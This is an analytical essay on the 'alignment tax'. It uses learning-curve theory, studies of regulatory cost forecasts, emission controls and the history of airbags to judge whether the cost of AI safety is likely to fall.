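# How safety costs fell in other industries, and what that implies for the cost of AI alignment

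## The alignment tax and three ways to measure what safety costs

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned alternative. An aligned system, roughly, is one that reliably tries to do what the people using it want. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because the extra cost may be computing power ("compute"), development time or lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, which leaves nobody a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and no system. It can also be negative. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems to follow the law, uses the term "alignment subsidy" for cases in which alignment makes a system work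 better.

Developers have measured the cost of AI safeguards for only a few years, so it is hard to tell from AI alone whether the tax will shrink as techniques mature. Makers of airliners, nuclear reactors and secure software have decades of experience paying for safety, and their records are the obvious place to look for a trend.

### Origin of the idea

The idea of an alignment tax came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, and the name spread through Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on alignment. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to a talk Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, in which he credited Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", meaning the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply competent.

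Yudkowsky (2017) measured the cost in time in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. He proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more serial time (elapsed time, not hours of labour) or two years more, whichever is less.

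Much of his case rested on other industries. He wrote that NASA had produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. The programmers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, had to keep their code smaller than that of larger Linux projects and probably spent well over 50% more time on each function. He also said that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These are a well-read person's recollections, several of them qualified with "probably", and he gave no cost data. Even if they are all right, they describe the size of the safety premium at one moment and don't show whether it is falling. The extra cost of keeping a rocket from exploding could be large and still halve every decade.

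The EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarizes two responses to the tax that Christiano distinguished. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or making other algorithms easier to align. Reducing the tax also makes it easier to persuade developers to accept it. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) that in a competitive market even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a less aligned rival. For an AI system that does alignment research and has no competitors, he thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold cost might be acceptable.

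### The hopeful argument

The hopeful view is that the tax will come down largely through ordinary industrial experience. In steps:

1. Safeguards are expensive when they are new.
2. Practice and standardization (repeated use of the same design, part or procedure) make them cheap.
3. AI safeguards are new.
4. Today's alignment tax therefore overstates tomorrow's.

Some early experience at OpenAI fits the claim about practice. Leike reported that training GPT-3, a large language model, to follow instructions took his team about nine months, including the time to collect examples and human comparisons, train further models on them and evaluate the results. By the time he wrote, the team could reuse much of the code and data and produce a fairly good model within three months. But he argued that a faster version of this procedure won't help once more capable models do work that people struggle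 to evaluate, because developers will then need different techniques.

The claim that safeguards start out expensive is also open to doubt. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an essay from 2022, sketches a history of the car in which the opposite happened. The first cars were so dangerous that making them safer was part of making them useful. Later safety measures made driving less pleasant (seat belts were very unpopular when governments first required them), and cars still lack some features that would save lives because those features would take away too much of what drivers want. On this account, the tax starts near or below zero and then rises. The essay gives no cost figures, so this is only a possibility.

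### Unit cost, total safety bill and safety share

A larger difficulty lies between the premise about practice and the conclusion. Practice makes a particular safeguard cheaper. The alignment tax covers every safeguard that a system carries, set against the cost of the system. Three quantities are in play:

- **Unit cost** is what one given safeguard costs per car, reactor, program or AI query.
- The **total safety bill** is the cost of all the safeguards that a product carries at a given date.
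- The **safety share** is the total safety bill divided by the price or cost of the whole product.

A hypothetical carmaker shows how far the three measures can diverge. Its early model's only safeguard is airbags, which cost $400 per car. Ten years later the same airbags cost $100, but the car also has stability control, a stronger frame and a reversing camera, and these three additions cost $900 in total. The whole car costs $20,000 to build in both years, adjusted for inflation.

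| | Early model | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost of the airbags | $400 | $100 |
| Other safeguards | $0 | $900 |
| Total safety bill | $400 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the whole car | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Safety share | 2% | 5% |

The unit cost has fallen by three quarters, while the total safety bill and the safety share have both risen two and a half times. An engineer who follows airbags and an accountant who follows the whole car will therefore both be right when the first reports that learning has made airbags much cheaper and the second that safety has never been so expensive.

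The safety share is the measure closest to the alignment tax. The share divides the cost of safety by the product's total cost, while the tax divides it by the cost of the unprotected product. In the later year, the tax is therefore $1,000 on $19,000, or 5.3%, compared with a share of 5%. The difference is trivial at this level but grows with the share. When safety makes up half of a product's cost, the tax is 100%.

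The share also depends on factors unrelated to safety. If the later car were more luxurious and cost $60,000 to build, the same $1,000 would be 1.7% of the total, less than in the early model. If manufacturing had improved so much that the car cost $10,000, the share would be 10%. The second case matters for AI because when the cost of answering a query falls quickly, a safeguard whose own cost stays the same becomes a larger part of the total.

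The cost rose in the example because of greater stringency, meaning how much protection regulators, buyers or the makers themselves demand of a product at a given date. Car buyers wanted more protection ten years later, and got it. Nobody yet knows how much protection would be enough for AI. The essay on pop culture and taxes argues that developers can learn the real cost of alignment only in retrospect, once they have found all their mistakes, and perhaps not even then, because a failure that had a 1% chance of happening and did not happen may still have been worth preparing for. The measured cost of today's AI safeguards may therefore be well below the cost of an adequate set.

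Conversely, safety can have a high unit cost but make up a small share of total cost. Ozzie Gooen's *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* (2026) considers a safeguard so thorough that it makes an AI action 100 times as expensive, but applies to only 0.1% of actions. The whole system then costs about 10% more. Gooen compares this with a company that lets a few trusted employees use its bank account and has everyone else send them requests. The small increase depends heavily on picking out the dangerous actions accurately. If the developer has to apply the safeguard to 1% of actions to catch them all, it roughly doubles the cost of the system.

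Lost performance can be included in this accounting by converting it into compute. Leike proposes measuring how much extra compute an aligned model needs, when it runs, to match the unaligned model's performance. If it must make two attempts at every task and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must make four attempts at a tenth of all tasks, Leike gives 40%, although counting only the three additional attempts makes it 30%. This percentage is an overhead, which is the extra running time, memory or compute that a safeguard uses, as a percentage of what the unprotected system uses.

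Delay is harder to convert into dollars, so AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* treats date, cost and performance separately. It rates one family of proposals, training advanced AI systems to have human values, as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but likely to arrive late. A project can spend a small share of its budget on safety and still lose two years, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

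### One-off and recurring costs

Some safety costs are one-off, such as the research that discovers a safeguard, and others recur with every unit, such as running that safeguard on each query. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. Most of that effort did not depend on the size of the model, so a model ten times larger would have needed about the same amount of work, and the share would have been much smaller. Leike added that in practice the opposite probably happens, because an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team. This is another case of stringency rising with the value of the product.

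Spreading a one-off cost over more units can also look like learning. Suppose a company spends $10 million on research into a safeguard and then sells a million units. The research costs $10 per unit. At two million units it costs $5, and at a hundred million it costs 10 cents. The research cost per unit halves each time total sales double, even if the company gets no better at making the safeguard. Average costs that include research will show this decline along with any real improvement.

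The saving lasts only if research keeps up with new models. Christiano (2017), in *Desiderata for AI alignment*, warned that alignment methods which stop working on stronger systems require continuing research, and that it is easy to be too optimistic about how much. The research cost then recurs with every generation of models. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, similarly distinguishes "once-and-done" problems, such as fireproofing buildings, from "ongoing" ones, such as computer security. Christiano's test of success was that the fraction of resources going to alignment research and run-time overhead should fall towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. A fall in the cost of any one safeguard would not meet this test by itself, because the test applies to the total share of resources spent on safety.

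### The learning curve

The usual way to put numbers on the effect of practice is the learning curve, a relation in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C(Q) = C1 × Q^(-b)

Here Q is the number of units produced so far, C(Q) is the cost of the latest unit, C1 is the cost of the first, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), which is called the progress rate. The learning rate is the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling, 1 - 2^(-b).

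With a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. After ten doublings, unit 1,024 costs about $107. The next 1,024 units are only one more doubling, so they lower the cost only to about $86. At a constant rate of production, each further 20% reduction takes twice as long as the one before. If b is negative, cost rises with experience, which is called negative learning.

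Two choices matter a great deal in applying the formula to AI. The first is what to count as production. If we count model generations, cumulative production doubles three times between the first and the eighth, which cuts unit cost by about half at a 20% learning rate. If we count queries instead, a millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which cuts unit cost by almost 99% at the same learning rate. The formula doesn't specify which to count.

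The other is stringency, which the formula leaves out because it describes a product that stays the same. If all safeguards cost the same and each gets 20% cheaper per doubling, but the number people demand grows by 25% per doubling, the total safety bill stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If the rest of the product also gets 20% cheaper per doubling, *any* growth in the number of safeguards raises the safety share. The four steps of the hopeful argument therefore omit a necessary premise, that the total safety bill grows more slowly than the cost of the product, or falls faster.

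### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Long cost series for manufactured goods can show whether unit cost falls at a steady rate, and how well a past rate predicts a later one. They are evidence about the effects of practice, but have little to do with stringency. Comparisons between the predicted and actual costs of safety and pollution rules test whether people overestimate the cost of a safeguard before industry has had to install it, which is closer to the hopeful conclusion.

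The history of airliner maintenance and certification can show how procedures and their costs changed while the demand for safety stayed high. Nuclear reactors are the best case for studying the combined effects of stringency, standardization and experience. Statistical studies of reactor construction costs try to separate these effects, but this is difficult because all three factors changed over the same years. Software benchmarks precisely measure the overhead of a single protection, while field data show whether users keep it enabled. Repeated measurements of AI safeguards are the only direct evidence on the alignment tax, but they cover a shorter period than the other evidence.

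## Learning-curve theory and long cost series

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed the learning curve to describe the cost of building a given aircraft model in a given plant. He observed that the cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and later researchers found about the same drop for many aircraft. Economists now also call the relation the experience curve or Wright's law. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, recount that Wright later headed US aircraft production during the Second World War, and that the government often used his law when negotiating prices with manufacturers.

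### Why cost might fall with experience

The economist Kenneth Arrow built the idea into a theory of economic growth in 1962. In his model, firms learn by making and installing new machines, so he measured experience by total past investment. Each machine reflects what the economy had learned by the time it was built. Because other firms can use the resulting knowledge without paying for it, firms left to themselves invest too little. If safeguards work the same way, the first company to adopt one pays for lessons that its competitors get for free.

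Practice is the simplest explanation for the fall in cost. In psychological experiments, people get faster at tasks such as rolling cigars or reading inverted text, and the gains follow a power law much like Wright's. But the studies that Lafond and colleagues review suggest that a factory's learning curve reflects more than practice. Leonard Rapping credited experience for the fall in labour needed to build Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the war. Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that most of the saving in labour came from extra machinery. Management seems to matter too, since the speed of improvement varied more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard.

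Research is harder to separate from experience, because a firm that makes more of something has more reason to study how to make it cheaply. At one large chemical company, cost tracked cumulative output most closely for products that had specific projects to improve how they were made. Research can also raise costs. A study of Indian firms found that research-heavy industries tended to have negative learning rates, apparently because the research went into making better products. The cost of a safeguard could likewise rise because each version protects people better than the last.

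### Independent and interlocked parts

None of these explanations accounts for why some products learn faster than others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, proposed that the answer lies partly in how much a design's parts depend on one another. Their model treats a product as a set of parts, each with its own cost, and improves it by trial and error:

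1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find every part whose cost depends on it, including the part itself.
3. Draw new random costs for all of those parts.
4. Keep the change if the new costs add up to less than the old ones, and otherwise discard it.

After many attempts, cost falls in proportion to t^(-1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts, d is the number of parts that each part affects (counting itself), and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of parts, so a product with a thousand independent parts eventually improves at the same rate as one with ten.

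Suppose two safeguards each have three parts that cost $100 apiece, and a redesigned part is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $1,000, which makes γ equal to 1. In the first safeguard the parts are independent, so redesigning one has a 10% chance of making it cheaper. The second has interlocked parts, so changing one means changing all three, and the redesign is cheaper only if the three new costs total less than $300. The chance of that is 0.3³/6, or about 1 in 220.

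The gap widens as the product improves. Once each part costs $50, an independent redesign succeeds 5% of the time and an interlocked one about once in 1,800 attempts. Halving the cost has therefore doubled the wait for the next improvement in the independent design and multiplied it by eight in the interlocked design. The long-run formula gives these costs, starting from a point at which both designs cost $300:

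| Total attempts, relative to the start | Independent parts | Interlocked parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $300 |
| 8 | $37.50 | $150 |
| 64 | $4.70 | $75 |

If attempts rise in proportion to production, the independent design has a learning rate of 50% and the interlocked one about 21%, close to Wright's figure for aircraft.

Most real designs are uneven, with some parts easy to change and others connected to many other parts. The part that improves most slowly eventually accounts for most of the cost, and progress comes in occasional large drops separated by long periods of little change. McNerney and colleagues checked their formula against computer simulations, but they did not measure the dependencies in a range of real products and compare them with learning rates, so the mechanism is plausible but not established. If it is right, a safeguard that engineers can alter without touching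 the rest of the product should get cheaper faster than one that runs throughout it.

### How well the curves forecast

A curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Two of the formulas were Wright's law and a version of it with a one-year lag. The main alternative was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of how much is produced. Another formula tied cost to annual output, to capture economies of scale, and the remaining two combined elements of the others.

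Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data available at some past date, forecast the cost in later years and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 37,745 measurements of error. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The formula based on annual output was worse over short periods, though not dramatically, which suggests that scale explains a good part of what people call learning. One of the mixtures, which let cost depend on both time and cumulative output, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison.

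They measured error as the square root of the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs. This error started at 0.16–0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year, so a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

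Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the error should grow with the forecasting horizon. They assumed that the logarithm of cost moves each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error is then

E = (m - 1)/(m - 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and the unit is the square of the technology's own year-to-year volatility. The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, and τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend in the first place. With five yearly changes, E is 2.4 one year ahead, 60 at ten years and 200 at twenty. Taking square roots, the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With sixteen yearly changes the error at twenty years is only about half as large,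 so a longer history helps a lot.

To test this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. A version of the model that allows for this matched the data well. Applied to solar panels, whose price had been falling about 10% a year, it gave a 5% chance that they would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

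These results support the hopeful argument to the extent that established cost trends tend to persist, but they don't show that a new technology's costs will fall. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost was rising. Their error estimates therefore apply to technologies already known to be getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond also point out that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, and that this has affected the historical prices of coal and nuclear power. A price series that appears to track manufacturing skill can therefore also include the cost of meeting stricter standards.

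The forecasts have no consistent bias that a planner could correct for. Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted when the forecasts looked more than eleven years ahead. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and formulas predicted.

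### Scrubbers and nitrogen oxide controls

Most of the products in these databases had willing buyers. Pollution controls are closer to many safety measures, because a power company has little reason to buy them unless a government requires it to. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004) studied two ways of cleaning the exhaust gas of coal-fired plants in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies*. Scrubbers remove sulphur dioxide, usually by reacting it with limestone. Selective catalytic reduction turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water by adding ammonia in the presence of a catalyst.

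The price of a scrubber depends on the size of the plant, the coal it burns and the emission limit it has to meet. Rubin and colleagues therefore adjusted a series of engineering cost studies to a standard case, a 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulphur coal and removing 90% of the sulphur dioxide. They did the same for catalytic systems that remove 80% of nitrogen oxides. With each doubling of worldwide capacity, the cost of building the equipment fell by 11% for scrubbers and 12% for catalytic systems. Other energy technologies had a median learning rate of 16%, with most between 4% and 30%, so the cost of the mandated equipment fell at an ordinary but fairly slow pace. At 11%, capacity has to grow about 64-fold to halve the cost.

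Projected running costs fell faster. For scrubbers they dropped 40% in 13 years, which implies a learning rate of about 22%. The rate for catalytic systems was 28%, but Rubin and colleagues regard this as an upper bound. Early projections assumed that a catalyst would last only as long as its manufacturer guaranteed, typically one year in an American coal plant, but later experience showed that it would last more than four times as long. Some of the apparent fall in cost therefore came from correcting early pessimism. American engineers had also designed the systems conservatively at first, because they feared that high-sulphur American coal would cause problems that Japanese and German plants had not faced.

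Both cases involve several of the mechanisms described earlier. Scrubbers became cheaper through better control of their chemistry, more durable materials and simpler designs, and much of this came from sustained research. Catalyst prices halved during the 1990s although the prices of the main metals in them did not fall systematically, so the savings came from better manufacturing and competition between suppliers. Rubin and colleagues expected the improvement to level off after 30 or 40 years, as it has for many other technologies.

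Regulation seems to have started the process. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) found in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* that government rules, and the expectation of them, induced more invention in sulphur dioxide control than public research spending did. Patent records suggest the same pattern for nitrogen oxides. According to *Technology innovations and experience curves for nitrogen oxides control technologies*, innovation in Japan, Germany and the United States came only once strict rules were in place.

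The same rules increased the amount of protection plants had to buy. Under the American standard of 1971, a new plant could avoid installing a scrubber by burning low-sulphur coal. A revised standard required plants built after 1978 to remove 70–90% of their sulphur dioxide, which in effect meant that every new coal plant needed a scrubber. Scrubbers improved from about 90% removal to as much as 98–99%, and regulators often tightened the limits for new plants to match. For nitrogen oxides, American rules stayed mild until 1994 and then required cuts averaging about 85% at existing plants. Rubin and colleagues held the standard fixed and left the cost of tightening it for later research. Their figures of 11% and 12% are therefore good measures of unit cost, but give little indication of whether a power company's total safety bill rose or fell.

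### Separating experience from time

The evidence so far doesn't show whether production causes cost to fall. Suppose a product's cumulative output doubles every three years, and its cost falls by 20% every three years because of better materials developed in another industry. A graph of cost against output will show a perfect 20% learning rate, even if the manufacturer has learned nothing. Nagy and colleagues found that output had grown roughly exponentially in almost all of their 62 cases, which is why Wright's law and Moore's law performed so similarly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Nagy and colleagues concluded that telling the laws apart would require enough products whose output did not grow exponentially.

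Causation can also run backwards, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus showed how badly this can mislead. Suppose cost falls 3% a year for reasons unrelated to production, demand would grow 5% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales. Output then grows about 8% a year. Someone who attributes the whole fall in cost to experience will estimate b, the exponent in Wright's law, as 3/8 and report a learning rate of 23%, even though the true rate is zero.

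Lafond and colleagues used US military production in the Second World War to get round both problems. Military need largely determined what the United States ordered, so price influenced output less than it does in peacetime. Output also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so it did not simply increase with time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car continued to fall, as Wright's law predicts when cumulative output is still growing.

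The researchers assembled three datasets. One had monthly labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another had an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products. The last consisted of price indices for contracts by branch of the War Department, seven of which went into the main analysis. For each, they estimated the effect of experience with and without a time trend, meaning a steady fall in cost that has nothing to do with how much of that product anyone has made. Converted into learning rates, their results are:

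| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall credited to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience thus accounts for between 40% and two thirds of the fall. The journal version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise concludes that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally. Experience had its largest effect on labour hours in an industry dominated by aircraft, where Wright first noticed the effect. Labour hours can also fall because a factory buys more machines, so the unit costs and contract prices are probably a better guide to what a buyer would save.

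The estimates for contract prices are the least reliable. With a time trend included, the effect of experience falls just short of conventional statistical significance. It disappears if each branch has its own trend, although the estimate is then very uncertain. The results also depend on the researchers' estimates of how much of each product American industry had made before the war. They tried a range of assumptions and found that the share credited to time could not plausibly exceed about 70%.

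The distinction matters little for a forecast in which output keeps growing at its usual pace, since experience and time will then continue to move together, but it matters a great deal to anyone hoping to make a safeguard cheap by requiring everybody to use it. Based on the contract prices, a tenfold increase in cumulative output appears to cut cost by 35% if the whole decline is attributed to experience. Once the time trend is removed, the cut is 22%, and the rest of the decline comes only as time passes.

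Even the smaller figure may be too optimistic for a safeguard whose design is still changing. Wartime factories mostly built fixed designs in huge numbers. Boeing settled the basic design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of the eventual 6,981, and later versions differed mainly in small changes to fit new weapons. Lafond and colleagues caution that many of the products for which governments now use learning curves go through successive designs, and their wartime data cannot show how much experience carries over from one design to the next.

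## Predicted and actual costs of safety and pollution rules

When people say that a safeguard "started expensive", they are often referring to a forecast made before anybody had installed it. A common example is the American programme of the 1990s to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants. Some early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 per ton, but a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150 when Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) wrote *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. The tenfold gap is between a prediction and a later price, so it doesn't show that learning cut costs tenfold. Correcting a bad prediction lowers the expected cost once, whereas learning keeps lowering the actual cost as production grows.

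Suppose a regulator expects a rule to make 1,000 factories install a filter at $1 million each, for a total of $1 billion. The rule ends up costing $500 million. Any of these histories would produce that result:

| What happened | Filters installed | Average cost of a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Half the factories ignored the rule | 500 | $1 million |
| Half the factories already had filters | 500 | $1 million |
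| The regulator overlooked a cheaper filter already on sale | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| Filters got cheaper as factories installed them | 1,000 | $500,000 |

Experience made the safeguard cheaper only in the last of the four cases. The total cost is the same in all of them, and even the unit cost doesn't distinguish the third case from the fourth.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Harrington and his co-authors, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, looked for rules that had a cost forecast from the regulator and a fairly detailed later estimate of the actual cost, usually by an independent researcher. They consulted more than 50 experts and found 25. Ten came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), eight from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and three from other countries. Most dealt with hazards such as leaded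 petrol, asbestos, cotton dust and pesticides, and two were congestion charges.

A forecast counted as accurate if the later estimate fell within the forecast's error range, or within 25% of the forecast if the regulator had given a single figure. Unit cost usually meant the cost of removing a given amount of pollution, though for some rules it was the cost per car or per acre.

| Forecast of | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
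|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unit cost | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules. Its result for total cost is similar, with 14 forecasts too high and three too low.

Twice as many unit-cost forecasts were too high as too low, but most of the overestimates came from rules that relied on economic incentives, such as permits that companies could trade. Regulators overestimated the unit cost of seven of the eight incentive-based rules in the sample of 25. Among the other 17, five forecasts were too high, six were too low and six were about right. Incentives let each company choose how to cut pollution, so companies can find cheap methods that a regulator would not think of. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that incentive-based rules are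 a tiny fraction of all regulation, and that their sample may be especially prone to overestimates.

Later reviews are no more conclusive. OMB (2005), a report to Congress by the White House Office of Management and Budget, gathered 47 federal rules for which someone had published information after the rule took effect. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, include it among several older reviews that lean towards finding overestimates, but consider this evidence only suggestive. Of the 18 EPA rules in the OMB review, 13 rested on one unpublished study and only five were economically significant. Some of the rest came from Harrington's work, so the OMB review is not independent of his.

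In 2014 EPA published a study of five of its own rules, using a common procedure for all of them. The results were mixed:

- Pulp and paper mills spent 55% less on equipment than EPA had forecast for one rule.
- Under a second pulp and paper rule, equipment cost about 25% less than forecast at mills that used a flexible way of complying. There was too little evidence to judge the others.
- Giving up the pesticide methyl bromide probably cost Californian strawberry growers less than expected.
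- Pollution standards probably cost more than expected for some types of locomotive, although this finding depends mainly on information from a single industry expert.
- The evidence on removing arsenic from drinking water did not point clearly either way.

Fraas and colleagues combined these cases with other peer-reviewed work, for a total of 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Two of the three reviewers work at EPA and wrote some of the case studies themselves. The reviewers could judge the total cost of only three rules. The forecast was probably too high for two and about right for the third, the sulphur dioxide programme. Power plants spent roughly $700–900 million a year on it in 1995 and 1996, against an EPA forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion. The well-known tenfold gap between predicted and actual cost comes from comparing an extreme industry estimate with a permit price, while EPA's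 forecast of the total was fairly accurate in the early years. For unit costs, the reviewers found four probable overestimates and two probable underestimates, often for only some of the companies affected. They drew no general conclusion about whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

### Low bills from less protection

In the 1999 study, 12 rules had a lower total cost than forecast. Only seven of them also had a lower unit cost than forecast. The unit cost was about as forecast for two and higher for three.

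OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens is one of the three. Steelmakers spent far less than OSHA had predicted, mainly because many did not fully comply. OSHA expected companies to meet its 1978 lead standard by re-engineering their plants to reduce lead in the air. Companies mostly gave workers protective gear instead, and the air stayed heavily contaminated for years. Harrington and colleagues point out that when regulators underestimate the unit cost of a safeguard, total spending can end up low because companies look for ways to avoid a safeguard that proves expensive. Companies then spend less because they provide less safety, so the lower total doesn't show that safety has become cheaper.

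A rule's total cost can also be lower than predicted because the problem was smaller than the regulator believed. OSHA forecast the unit cost of its 1972 asbestos rule about correctly but overestimated how much asbestos workers were breathing in, so there was less to remove than it expected.

### Cheaper methods that nobody had counted on

When the unit cost was lower than predicted, it was usually because the forecast had left out a method that people went on to use. Controlling vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, cost 20–25% of what OSHA had predicted. Within a year of the rule, manufacturers had a new process that improved production and reduced workers' exposure. In another case, officials estimated that a limit on a pesticide residue would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers took various steps to protect their herds and had to destroy only three cows.

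Some of these methods were new and others were already within reach. In 1986 nobody could commercially produce HFC-134a, the chemical that replaced ozone-destroying CFCs in most new American car air conditioners from 1991. But when the EPA forecast that car factories would mostly install expensive equipment to control paint fumes, several manufacturers and paint suppliers were already working on cleaner paints. Most of the industry probably complied by changing its paint, at much lower cost.

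Neither kind of saving is a learning curve in Wright's sense, because companies switched to a different safeguard rather than just getting better at making the first one. Each saving was a single step, which gives little basis for predicting another. A regulator can also count on a new method that never arrives. EPA assumed in its renewable fuel rule that refiners would soon be making large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste. They did not, and the rule probably cost more than EPA had forecast.

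Sometimes a forecast that proved too high was reasonable when regulators made it. The 1986 forecast of the cost of phasing out CFCs was too high. Two years later, after intensive research into substitutes, EPA made a forecast whose upper end was roughly right and whose other estimates were too low. Harrington and colleagues suggest that when industry protests delay a rule, the delay gives companies time to find cheaper methods. If the regulator had acted at once, the cost might have been close to the original forecast.

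### Who makes the forecast

Regulators have reasons to estimate costs on the high side. Many American laws require them to base a standard on technology that is already available, so they use the price of that technology even though companies will use something cheaper if they can find it. A high estimate is also safer in court, and while companies complain when an estimate is too low, nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high. Estimates can also end up too high because regulators often relax a rule shortly before issuing it and don't always lower the cost estimate to match.

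Much of the data used to estimate a rule's cost comes from the companies it would regulate, which have an incentive to exaggerate if they expect to lose money. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to OMB, adds that the data are often confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. Companies can also overestimate costs unintentionally. They have little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to meet a rule that may never take effect, so they quote the price of equipment already on the market. A consultancy's 1980 study found that EPA's forecasts of spending on pollution equipment ranged from 26% below to 156% above reported spending, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

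By contrast, governments are notorious for underestimating the cost of public projects such as stadiums, motorways and weapons. Harrington and colleagues ask why, if technical progress makes regulations cheaper than expected, it so rarely does the same for these projects. Incentives are probably part of the answer, since an agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, while the companies facing a new rule usually want to stop it.

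### Air bags

American regulators first proposed requiring air bags in 1969, and the argument over them lasted more than twenty years. According to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a background paper from the early 1980s, General Motors told the government in 1970 that it would put air bags in all its cars by 1975. In 1973 it cut its plan for the 1974–75 models from 1 million cars to 150,000. It built about 10,000 and then stopped, citing weak demand, although company officials admitted they had done too little to promote the bags. It later ended its air-bag programme, calling the device economically infeasible.

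That judgement depended partly on how many airbags the company expected to sell, because the one-off cost of tooling would be spread across them. A manufacturer that expects few buyers and a regulator that plans to require airbags in every car can therefore honestly estimate very different costs for the same device.

The regulator and industry still disagreed widely in 1992 about what a driver's air bag would cost. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the regulator's estimate as $220 and industry's as about $600. Both added a markup for overheads and profit to the cost of the parts, but the regulator assumed lower markups and large production volumes. Neither could be sure which parts would be needed, because the rules specified how well a device must perform and left the design to manufacturers. Both figures were forecasts, so neither can serve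 as the starting point of a learning curve.

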